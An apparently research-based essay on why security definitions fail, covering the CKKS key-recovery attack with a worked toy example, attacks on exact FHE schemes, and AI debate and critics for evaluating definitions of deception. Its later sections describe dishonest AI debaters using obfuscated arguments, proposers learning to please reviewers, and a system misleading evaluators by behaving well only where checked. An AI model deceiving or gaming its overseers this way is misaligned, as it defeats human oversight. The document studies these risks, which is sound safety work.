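IND-CCA also excludes some schemes that are good enough for sending secret messages. If we modify a scheme that meets the definition so that every ciphertext carries an extra bit, and the recipient ignores that bit, the messages are as secret as before. But the new scheme fails IND-CCA, because an attacker can flip the extra bit in the challenge and request decryption of the result, which the definition allows because it is a different ciphertext.

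In 2003 Canetti, Krawczyk and Nielsen proposed weaker definitions that would admit such schemes. Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting (R)CCA Security and Replay Protection*, found that two of these are not weaker than IND-CCA, because a scheme can meet IND-CCA and fail them. They recommend judging a security definition against a particular application, such as a confidential channel between two people. An evaluator can then try to prove that every scheme meeting the definition makes the application secure. Someone still has to choose the application, but after that, whether the definition is strong enough for it is a question precise enough for a proof to settle.

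### A key hidden in the rounding error

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could have a cloud company work out its patients' average blood pressure without showing the company anyone's records. In 2017 Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published a scheme known by their initials, CKKS. Like related schemes, it adds a little random noise to each message during encryption. Exact schemes space the possible messages far enough apart that decryption can round the noise away. CKKS saves a good deal of computation by leaving the noise in and treating it as a rounding error, which people already tolerate when they calculate with measurements. CKKS meets IND-CPA under standard assumptions, and all the main homomorphic encryption libraries came to include it.

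Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2020, showed that people who see encrypted results together with their decryptions can work out the secret key. A toy version has a key made of two numbers, x and y. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks two random numbers, a₁ and a₂, and some small noise, e. The ciphertext consists of a₁, a₂ and

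b = a₁x + a₂y + m + e.

Someone with the key can subtract a₁x + a₂y from b, which leaves the approximate message, m + e. An attacker who sees this decrypted result can subtract it from b:

b − (m + e) = a₁x + a₂y.

The attacker now knows everything in this equation except x and y, and a second ciphertext gives a second equation. Suppose the message is 20 both times. The first ciphertext has a₁ = 10, a₂ = 7 and b = 86, and decrypts to 21. The second has a₁ = 4, a₂ = 9 and b = 75, and decrypts to 18. Then 10x + 7y = 65 and 4x + 9y = 57, so x = 3 and y = 5.

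If decryption had returned exactly 20 each time, the attacker would have learned only that 10x + 7y is close to 66 and that 4x + 9y is close to 55. The attacker could still try every possibility with two unknowns, but real keys have thousands. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of solving so many equations when each contains a small unknown error, and CKKS's decrypted results revealed those errors.

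IND-CPA does not cover this attack because the attacker in its game never sees a decrypted result. The omission is harmless for exact schemes, since an eavesdropper who knows the inputs and the calculation can work out the result anyway.

Li and Micciancio thought the basic idea of the attack was too simple to need testing, but they wondered whether the software might contain extra safeguards. So they tried the attack on the main open-source libraries, running it 100 times for each combination of settings. It recovered the key every time for most combinations, and the failures came with extreme settings. Each run took at most about a minute, mostly to encrypt the data and do the calculation. They told the libraries' developers in October 2020, and the developers quickly agreed that the threat was serious.

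### Was the definition at fault?

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and the referee encrypts either the first of every pair or the second of every pair. The attacker can have the referee calculate with the ciphertexts and can request the decryption of a result, provided that the exact answer would be the same either way. If the answers differed, the attacker could tell from the result which messages the referee had encrypted. Unlike in IND-CCA, the attacker can't submit ciphertexts they made themselves.

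Li and Micciancio originally wrote that the problem was with the definition, IND-CPA, which offered no reasonable security for approximate schemes. A year later, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022), they and two co-authors attributed the problem to approximate decryption rather than to IND-CPA "per se", which they said remains a good definition for exact schemes.

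Others emphasised how the scheme is used. Jung Hee Cheon, one of the designers of CKKS, soon responded with two colleagues. Their paper, *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020), discusses which applications the attack affects. The developers of the OpenFHE library write in *Making CKKS More Secure* that IND-CPA may not be strong enough for "some special practical applications". The attacker needs a decrypted result to subtract, so the attack does not work against a hospital that keeps its decrypted averages private.

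In the talk *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Stehlé (2024) discusses why anyone would do a confidential calculation and then reveal the result. Several organisations may share a key and all need to know the result. A client may also ask the server to repeat a calculation because the result looks wrong, and that request already tells the server something.

IND-CPA seems to have been sound for the schemes it was meant for, but that doesn't excuse the people who evaluated CKKS. Anyone deciding in 2017 whether to rely on the scheme had to judge whether IND-CPA was still the right definition once decrypted results contained noise. Because the definition's wording hadn't changed, reading it would not have prompted them to ask.

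No one had precisely defined "approximate" either. Li and colleagues point out that the paper introducing CKKS and the paper breaking it both used the word for schemes whose answers aren't exact, without limiting how inexact they could be. Li and colleagues needed such a limit to prove that a repair works. The repair adds enough fresh noise to each decrypted result to drown out the original noise. They also found that matching the added noise to the actual error in each ciphertext leaves the scheme open to attack, although it was plausible that this smaller amount would be enough.

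### A reassurance about exact schemes

Li and Micciancio also proved that for exact schemes, IND-CPA-D is equivalent to the old definition. The main idea is that the attacker may request a decryption only when they can already work out the correct answer, so the decryptions of an exact scheme give them no new information. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) recounts that until recently, cryptographers believed only approximate schemes were vulnerable.

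In January 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues showed in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that this was wrong for the exact schemes people use in practice. The proof assumes that decryption fails too rarely for any attacker to benefit. Most libraries accept a higher failure rate to run faster. Stehlé, a co-author of the paper, puts that rate between about one in 33,000 and one in a quadrillion.

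In Cheon and colleagues' simplest attack, the attacker has to find out whether a ciphertext contains "true" or "false". They request a second ciphertext that encrypts "false" and have the referee combine the two with "and". The result should be "false" whatever the first ciphertext contains, so the rules allow the attacker to see it decrypted. But if noise turns the second value into "true", which happens with probability p, the result equals the hidden value. The attacker can therefore guess correctly with probability ½ + p/2.

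They also recovered whole keys from OpenFHE's version of BFV, an exact scheme. They encrypted 0, then doubled the ciphertext 44 times by adding each result to itself. Each addition also doubled the noise, which grew to about 18 trillion times its original size and reached the part of the ciphertext that holds the message. Decryption then returned the original noise rather than 0, and that noise revealed the key much as it had in CKKS. According to Stehlé, OpenFHE had estimated the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 2²²⁷ because it multiplied the noise by 44, the number of additions, instead of doubling it 44 times.

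This attack was instantaneous, but others were far from practical. Stehlé estimates that an attacker would need about 65,000 years of processor time to collect enough wrong answers from another library, TFHE-rs.

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, including Micciancio, disagree in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, a preprint from February 2024. They argue that a scheme that fails too often isn't a correct exact scheme, so the theorem never covered it. They also regard the attack on BFV as a misuse of OpenFHE, because it bypassed the library's normal way of choosing settings to suit a calculation. They propose that security definitions specify which calculations a scheme has to support.

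Neither side disputes the proof. In the theorem, "exact" means that decryption practically never gives a wrong answer, but users of the software call a scheme exact if it works with whole numbers or bits rather than approximations. Because of this difference, someone who had checked every line of the proof could still be wrong about which programs it applied to.

The same gap can appear even when a computer checks the proof. In *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) used a proof-checking program to verify that adding noise to decrypted results makes approximate schemes secure under IND-CPA-D. Their theorem explicitly assumes that the error in a decrypted result never exceeds its stated limit, and they say that applying the theorem to CKKS would require further proofs. IND-CPA-D may not be the final definition either. In *IND-CPA-D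 of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) proposed a stronger definition and a new attack.

### Why faults take years to surface

Eighteen years passed before anyone pointed out the inconsistency in IND-CCA, and about as many before Ville showed what was wrong with von Mises's definition of a random sequence. A long delay alone does not show that a definition was hard to evaluate, because a fault can also last when few people look for it or when nobody has yet used the definition in a way that exposes it.

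Counting from 1984, IND-CPA lasted 36 years before Li and Micciancio's attack, mostly because the use in which it failed didn't exist yet. CKKS appeared only after the first 33 of those years, so evaluators had about three years to notice that IND-CPA didn't suit it. A committee that has relied on a definition of deception for years should likewise ask whether today's AI systems still resemble the ones the definition's proposers had in mind.

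Hardly anyone was using Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, and that lack of attention probably explains why it lasted a decade. Cryptographers used IND-CCA constantly, but someone designing a scheme mostly wants to know whether the scheme meets the definition. So hundreds of papers could rely on a definition while their authors spent very little time examining one clause of it.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can break encryption schemes, suggests that flaws in schemes also go unnoticed because people don't look closely for them. Two models independently found the same way to recover the secret key of SpoC, a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported the flaw before. But of the 14 schemes that models broke at full strength, only two had a flaw in the design. In ten of the others,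 the models exploited programming mistakes.

Difficulty is the most convincing explanation for the delay in finding the fault in von Mises's definition. Leading probabilists took a close interest in the definition, and showing the fault required a new way of constructing sequences.

The timing of independent discoveries can help separate these explanations. Stehlé notes that Checri and colleagues found the attack on BFV at about the same time as Cheon's group. If people came across a fault at random, on average once every three years, the chance of a second discovery within a month of the first would be only about 3%. More likely, something had recently made the fault easier to find. Guo and colleagues had just shown how to exploit optimistic estimates of the noise in CKKS, and Cheon's group adapted their method to BFV. Most of the three-year delay may therefore have been a wait for a good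 idea, after which at least two groups succeeded quickly.

Calendar years are a poor measure of how hard a fault is to find. Suppose finding one takes 500 hours of expert scrutiny. If experts together spend one hour a week on the definition, they will take almost ten years to find the fault. One person working full time would find it in about three months, and a team of twelve in little more than a week. We can't tell from publication dates how many hours people spent looking for faults.

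Even a record of those hours wouldn't show that evaluating is harder than producing. Somebody had to produce each faulty definition before others could wrongly accept it, so these cases involve mistakes by proposers as well as evaluators. They do show that experts can accept an exact definition for years without having established that it suits every use. They also give some reason to think that claimed defects can be checked quickly, since the library developers promptly confirmed the attack on CKKS and Popper accepted the objection to his definition within minutes.

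### The cases that nobody lists

You can't tell from a list of failed definitions how often definitions fail. If five have proved faulty, the known failure rate is 0.5% if cryptographers have adopted 1,000 definitions, but 25% if they have adopted 20. People seldom list the definitions that held up, because there is little to say about them. Two examples are IND-CPA, at least for exact schemes, and Turing's definition of a computable function.

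The list also leaves out faults that nobody has found, which makes evaluators look better than they are. Until 2020, for example, CKKS would have counted as a success for IND-CPA.

The published record also omits faults that someone caught early, so it exaggerates the typical delay. Suppose proposers write 100 faulty definitions. Colleagues catch 90 within a month, before publication, and the other ten last ten years on average. A historian who sees only the published cases will conclude that a fault typically lasts a decade, although most lasted less than a month. Recent definitions make the delay look shorter, because a fault introduced in 2017 can't yet have gone unnoticed for more than nine years.

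A fairer study would follow every security definition proposed at the main conferences in one year for the same length of time, whether or not it failed. Researchers would record who examined each definition, for how many hours and with what use in mind. They could also test reviewers on planted faults, as in the proposed card-game experiment, to help estimate how many real faults remain hidden.

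## Whether AI critics make definitions easier to evaluate

Popper accepted the proof against his definition within minutes, though nobody had found it for about a decade. Because checking a fault can be so much faster than finding one, AI systems could search for faults in a definition and people could check only the reported faults, as Christiano suggested for software. This plan fails if people can't tell good objections from bad ones, or if definitions have faults that the AI systems can't find.

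### A debate about one definition

In the simplest setup, one AI system proposes a definition, another lists suspected counterexamples, and a person judges each one. But models list many spurious counterexamples, and they accept counterexamples as valid more readily than people do. Debate adds a defender that can answer bad objections. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements, and that a human then judge which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing against each other, and one wins only if the other loses.

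Suppose a system proposes that to deceive someone is to tell them something you believe is false so that they will believe it. A debate might go as follows:

1. The critic describes a family who leave the lights on while they are on holiday so that burglars will think somebody is home. They deceive the burglars but tell them nothing.
2. The proposer replies that leaving the lights on is a way of telling people that somebody is home.
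3. The critic answers that nobody uses "tell" that way, and that a definition meant to cover such cases should use a broader word.
4. The judge decides whether the family told the burglars anything.

The judge didn't have to think of the family or survey other kinds of deception, but still had to check whether the claimed defect was real. In debate, people must also certify the definition after the proposer replaces "tell" with something broader.

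The proposer's reply about the lights relied on stretching a word's meaning. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters often did this in experiments with human debaters and judges. They made an ambiguous statement and later gave it whatever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and let its opponent question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. A critic could ask the saved copy of the proposer whether people can tell each other things without using words, and quote the answer to the judge. This remedy suits definitions particularly well because many disputes about them concern what a word in the definition covers.

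### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a flaw without knowing where the flaw is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw either, and the judge sees only a series of plausible steps.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example of an obfuscated argument concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring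 is much harder than testing for primality. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and those were much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

Honest arguments can be long too. Two examples each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

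When a definition has a clear counterexample, an AI critic can simply present it. The difficulty arises when the critic has good reason to distrust a definition but no counterexample. Suppose a proposer defends a definition of deception by dividing conversations into 100 types and arguing that the definition handles each type correctly. A critic that has seen every similar definition fail may rightly suspect a fault, but it can say only that there is probably one somewhere, and a critic attacking a sound definition can say the same.

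Critics can also obfuscate. A counterexample that takes 50 pages to describe may be spurious, and checking it, which was supposed to be easy for the judge, becomes a research project. A committee could ignore counterexamples longer than a page, but it would then miss real faults that appear only in complicated cases.

### Rules against fragile arguments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would need to show before relying on debate to make an AI system safe, and one requirement is that the debate be free of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw in such an argument. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability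 and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. A prover who argues that RSA-2048 is prime has to show that the estimator is wrong about the factors below X or those above it, and can't, because the prover doesn't know the factors either.

Under these rules, an honest estimator can on average defeat a false argument using not much more computation than its opponent. But an honest prover needs a stable argument to win, so some sound arguments also lose. An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

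According to a version of the paper dated July 2026, an earlier preprint defined "stable" using the probability of each claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim taken alone. The mistake caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected it.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the method to other alignment researchers. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views about obfuscated arguments. Rejecting every suspicious argument had always been possible, and the original difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look just like dishonest ones.

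*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method with stronger guarantees, and illustrates stability with an example. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of those 66 don't. An opponent who checks ten of the 66 at random has about a 95% chance of catching the lie. But if the debater says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, finding just one that doesn't would overturn the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The method lets the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the debater then loses.

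The claim that a definition has no counterexamples is as sensitive as a claim can be, because one bad case overturns it. A proposer who made that claim about thousands of cases would lose under these rules, even if it were true. A proposer can do better by claiming that the definition is approximately correct. Suppose a committee will accept a definition that is wrong about at most 5% of conversations, and the proposer says that it is wrong about 1%. If the true figure is above 5%, a critic who examines 75 random conversations has more than a 95% chance of finding one that the definition gets wrong, and the committee has to judge only that one. Debate can therefore help much more with evaluating a definition meant for sorting ordinary conversations than with evaluating one meant as a philosophical analysis.

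Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it relies only on human judges' answers to its questions and assumes nothing about how the judges reach them. Further progress would need some such assumption, as well as evidence that doesn't all fail together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that pieces of evidence can each look reliable even when they share a blind spot. Suppose nine AI systems each misjudge 5% of cases. Most of them will be wrong about the same case only about once in 30,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in 20 if they all make the same mistakes.

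These results are mathematical, and experimenters have only begun to test them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, which a test on contested definitions would lack.

### Mistakes that reviewers tend to miss

Proposers may also become better at getting faulty work past the critics and judges. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argue that people will find errors in AI-generated alignment research harder to catch than errors in human research, even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage it. Their first reason is that training AI systems on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss.

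AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested for scheming. Someone reviewing a definition knows to look for circularity and forgotten cases, but might not check whether the definition gives different results when the same conversation is formatted differently.

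AI systems that share training data are likely to share errors, so ten papers supporting a definition may all rest on one bad assumption. A critic built from the same model as the proposer may share that assumption. This is a serious worry because Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers from solvers that resemble them. People may also review AI-produced research quickly because there is so much of it, and some of it may rely on concepts they can't understand.

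If proposers learn to please reviewers, a smaller share of the accepted definitions could be sound. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed definitions are sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. They accept 18 sound definitions and 24 flawed ones, so 43% of the accepted definitions are sound. If proposers then learn what reviewers like and 60% of the flawed definitions pass, only 27% of those accepted are sound. Reviewers might mistake the increase in accepted definitions, from 42 to 66, for progress.

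| Situation | Sound definitions accepted | Flawed definitions accepted | Share of accepted definitions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposers | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Proposers who have learned to please | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| The same, with a critic who sinks half of the flawed and a tenth of the sound | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| The same, with a critic who sinks half of each | 9 | 24 | 27% |

In the last two rows, an AI critic argues against the definitions that reviewers were about to accept. If its objections mostly lead reviewers to reject flawed definitions, it undoes nearly all the damage. If it persuades them to reject sound and flawed definitions equally often, the share of accepted definitions that are sound doesn't change, and reviewers lose half of their sound definitions.

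AI systems may also get better at writing definitions. If half of the proposals were sound and 60% of the flawed ones still passed, 60% of the accepted definitions would be sound, which is better than at the start. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is a forecast that doesn't rule this out, and they acknowledge that many current AI errors are fairly easy to catch. More worryingly, they argue that science usually recovers from bad judgement through repeated testing, as it did when physicists abandoned the aether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, but a company that releases a dangerous system because of a bad definition may not get a second try.

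Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate will solve the problem. Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if people are better at making the smaller ones, and some of these may be just as contentious. A debate about a definition of deception might depend on whether a certain kind of flattery is deceptive, which may be what the committee originally disagreed about.

### How the definition was made

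Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because evaluators can look at more than the finished work. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow the physics, or can check the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. People usually combine them. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. The alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

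A committee judging an AI system's definition could ask how the system arrived at it. A definition that the system kept because a search for counterexamples found none deserves more trust than one it chose from 500 drafts because a model of the committee rated it highest. The committee could also use tools that examine the system's internal workings for signs of deception.

Carlsmith also suggests studying how AI systems generalise from work that people can check to work that they can't. If people can mark physics problems at the two easiest levels, they can train a system on the easiest and test it on the next. The results give some evidence of how it would do on harder problems that nobody can mark. For definitions, researchers could train a system on terms from board games, where a computer can check every case, and test it on technical terms that experts agree about. If the system did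 well on both, the committee would have a reason to take the system's definition of deception more seriously.

Bowkis and colleagues object that researchers can't measure whether a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. Carlsmith's method gives indirect evidence, which may be good enough for physics, where a harder problem still has a right answer. The step from board games to deception is less secure because people disagree about what a good answer about deception would be. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system deliberately misleading its evaluators could behave well on the tasks they can check and badly on the others.

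### Planting faults on purpose

Carlsmith also proposes testing evaluators by putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments. Researchers would see whether AI assistance helps people who can't spot the mistakes unaided. Because the researchers planted the mistakes, they would know where to find them, even in a subject that has no agreed answers.

Checkmate would make a good test case for definitions. A player is in checkmate when their king is under attack and they have no legal move. To make this definition too broad, researchers could delete "their king is under attack", which would include stalemate, where the player has no legal move but their king is not under attack. They could also replace "they have no legal move" with the plausible "their king has no safe square to move to", which would include positions where another piece can block the attack or capture the attacker. To make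 the definition too narrow, they could require the attacker to be a queen or a rook. A chess program can determine whether any position is checkmate, so the researchers would know how often each version is wrong.

Some judges would work alone, others with an AI critic, and others with a debate. They would need to see both sound and altered definitions, and some critics should argue against the sound ones too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harsher test, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A similar test with definitions would show how well judges find faults designed to escape them.

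Carlsmith proposed the test for philosophical arguments but did not run it, and it isn't clear that anyone has run such a test on definitions. Researchers have planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems review them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported all its measures. A missing condition in a definition is also an omission. Chess players would probably notice if a definition of checkmate left out the attack on the king, but nobody has a complete list of what a definition of deception should contain.

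The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it found, so even a critic that finds most of the faults can leave people with a lot to check. Some of the other comments may have identified genuine faults, since the papers weren't perfect before the errors were planted, but Litvak didn't measure how many were spurious. That would have required checking each comment individually, as *To Err Is Human* (2025) did with 316 suspected mistakes in 60 published AI papers.

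Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used a design closer to the one needed for definitions. They planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in astrophysics and machine learning papers, and also gave the AI systems unaltered copies. The best system in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning, a different system, found 81%. Most systems tended to find blatant errors more often than subtle ones, and most had false-positive rates below 10% on the unaltered papers. The choice of model mattered most. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

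Results like these probably overstate how well AI critics perform. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Human raters found that about a third of the planted contradictions they examined didn't fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot. Researchers who alter a definition should therefore check that it still reads naturally, as the faulty definitions of checkmate do.

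### Whether critics have helped people

AI critics need to find errors, and people need to make better decisions after reading their critiques. There is less evidence on the second point, and it is less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that their AI assistant was usually but not always right. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the assistant, but they would have got 75% by always accepting its first answer.

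Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which made it a little like a debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on questions the assistant got wrong, where a critic should help. But they were less inclined to follow the assistant in general, and the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate. In a second experiment, participants who checked the AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

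Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, and today's critics would argue better on both sides. Debate did better in earlier experiments, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises. Judges were more accurate when they heard two opposing models than when they heard a single adviser told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Real advisers are usually right more than half the time, so simply trusting them is harder to improve on. A committee should want to know whether a critic helps it do better than trusting the proposer, but nobody yet knows whether this is true for definitions.

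*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI, a large AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but complained that the AI reviews were poor at separating important problems from minor ones. The survey did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better decisions.

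A shared critique can also make reviewers agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people who judged a paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One of the four went back to the paper and worried that the critique might be biased. Four ratings are weak evidence, but a committee that reads one critic's report before forming its own views could easily mistake the critic's opinion for a consensus.

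The most relevant evidence for definitions may come from Cooper and colleagues, because their raters judged philosophical arguments. Before discussing her scores with the other raters, Emery Cooper rechecked most of them with access to the best models' judgements. Her average distance from the group's eventual scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She felt that most of the benefit came from looking again, and that the models' judgements added relatively little. Any trial of AI critics should therefore include a group of judges who are asked to reconsider the definition without a critic.
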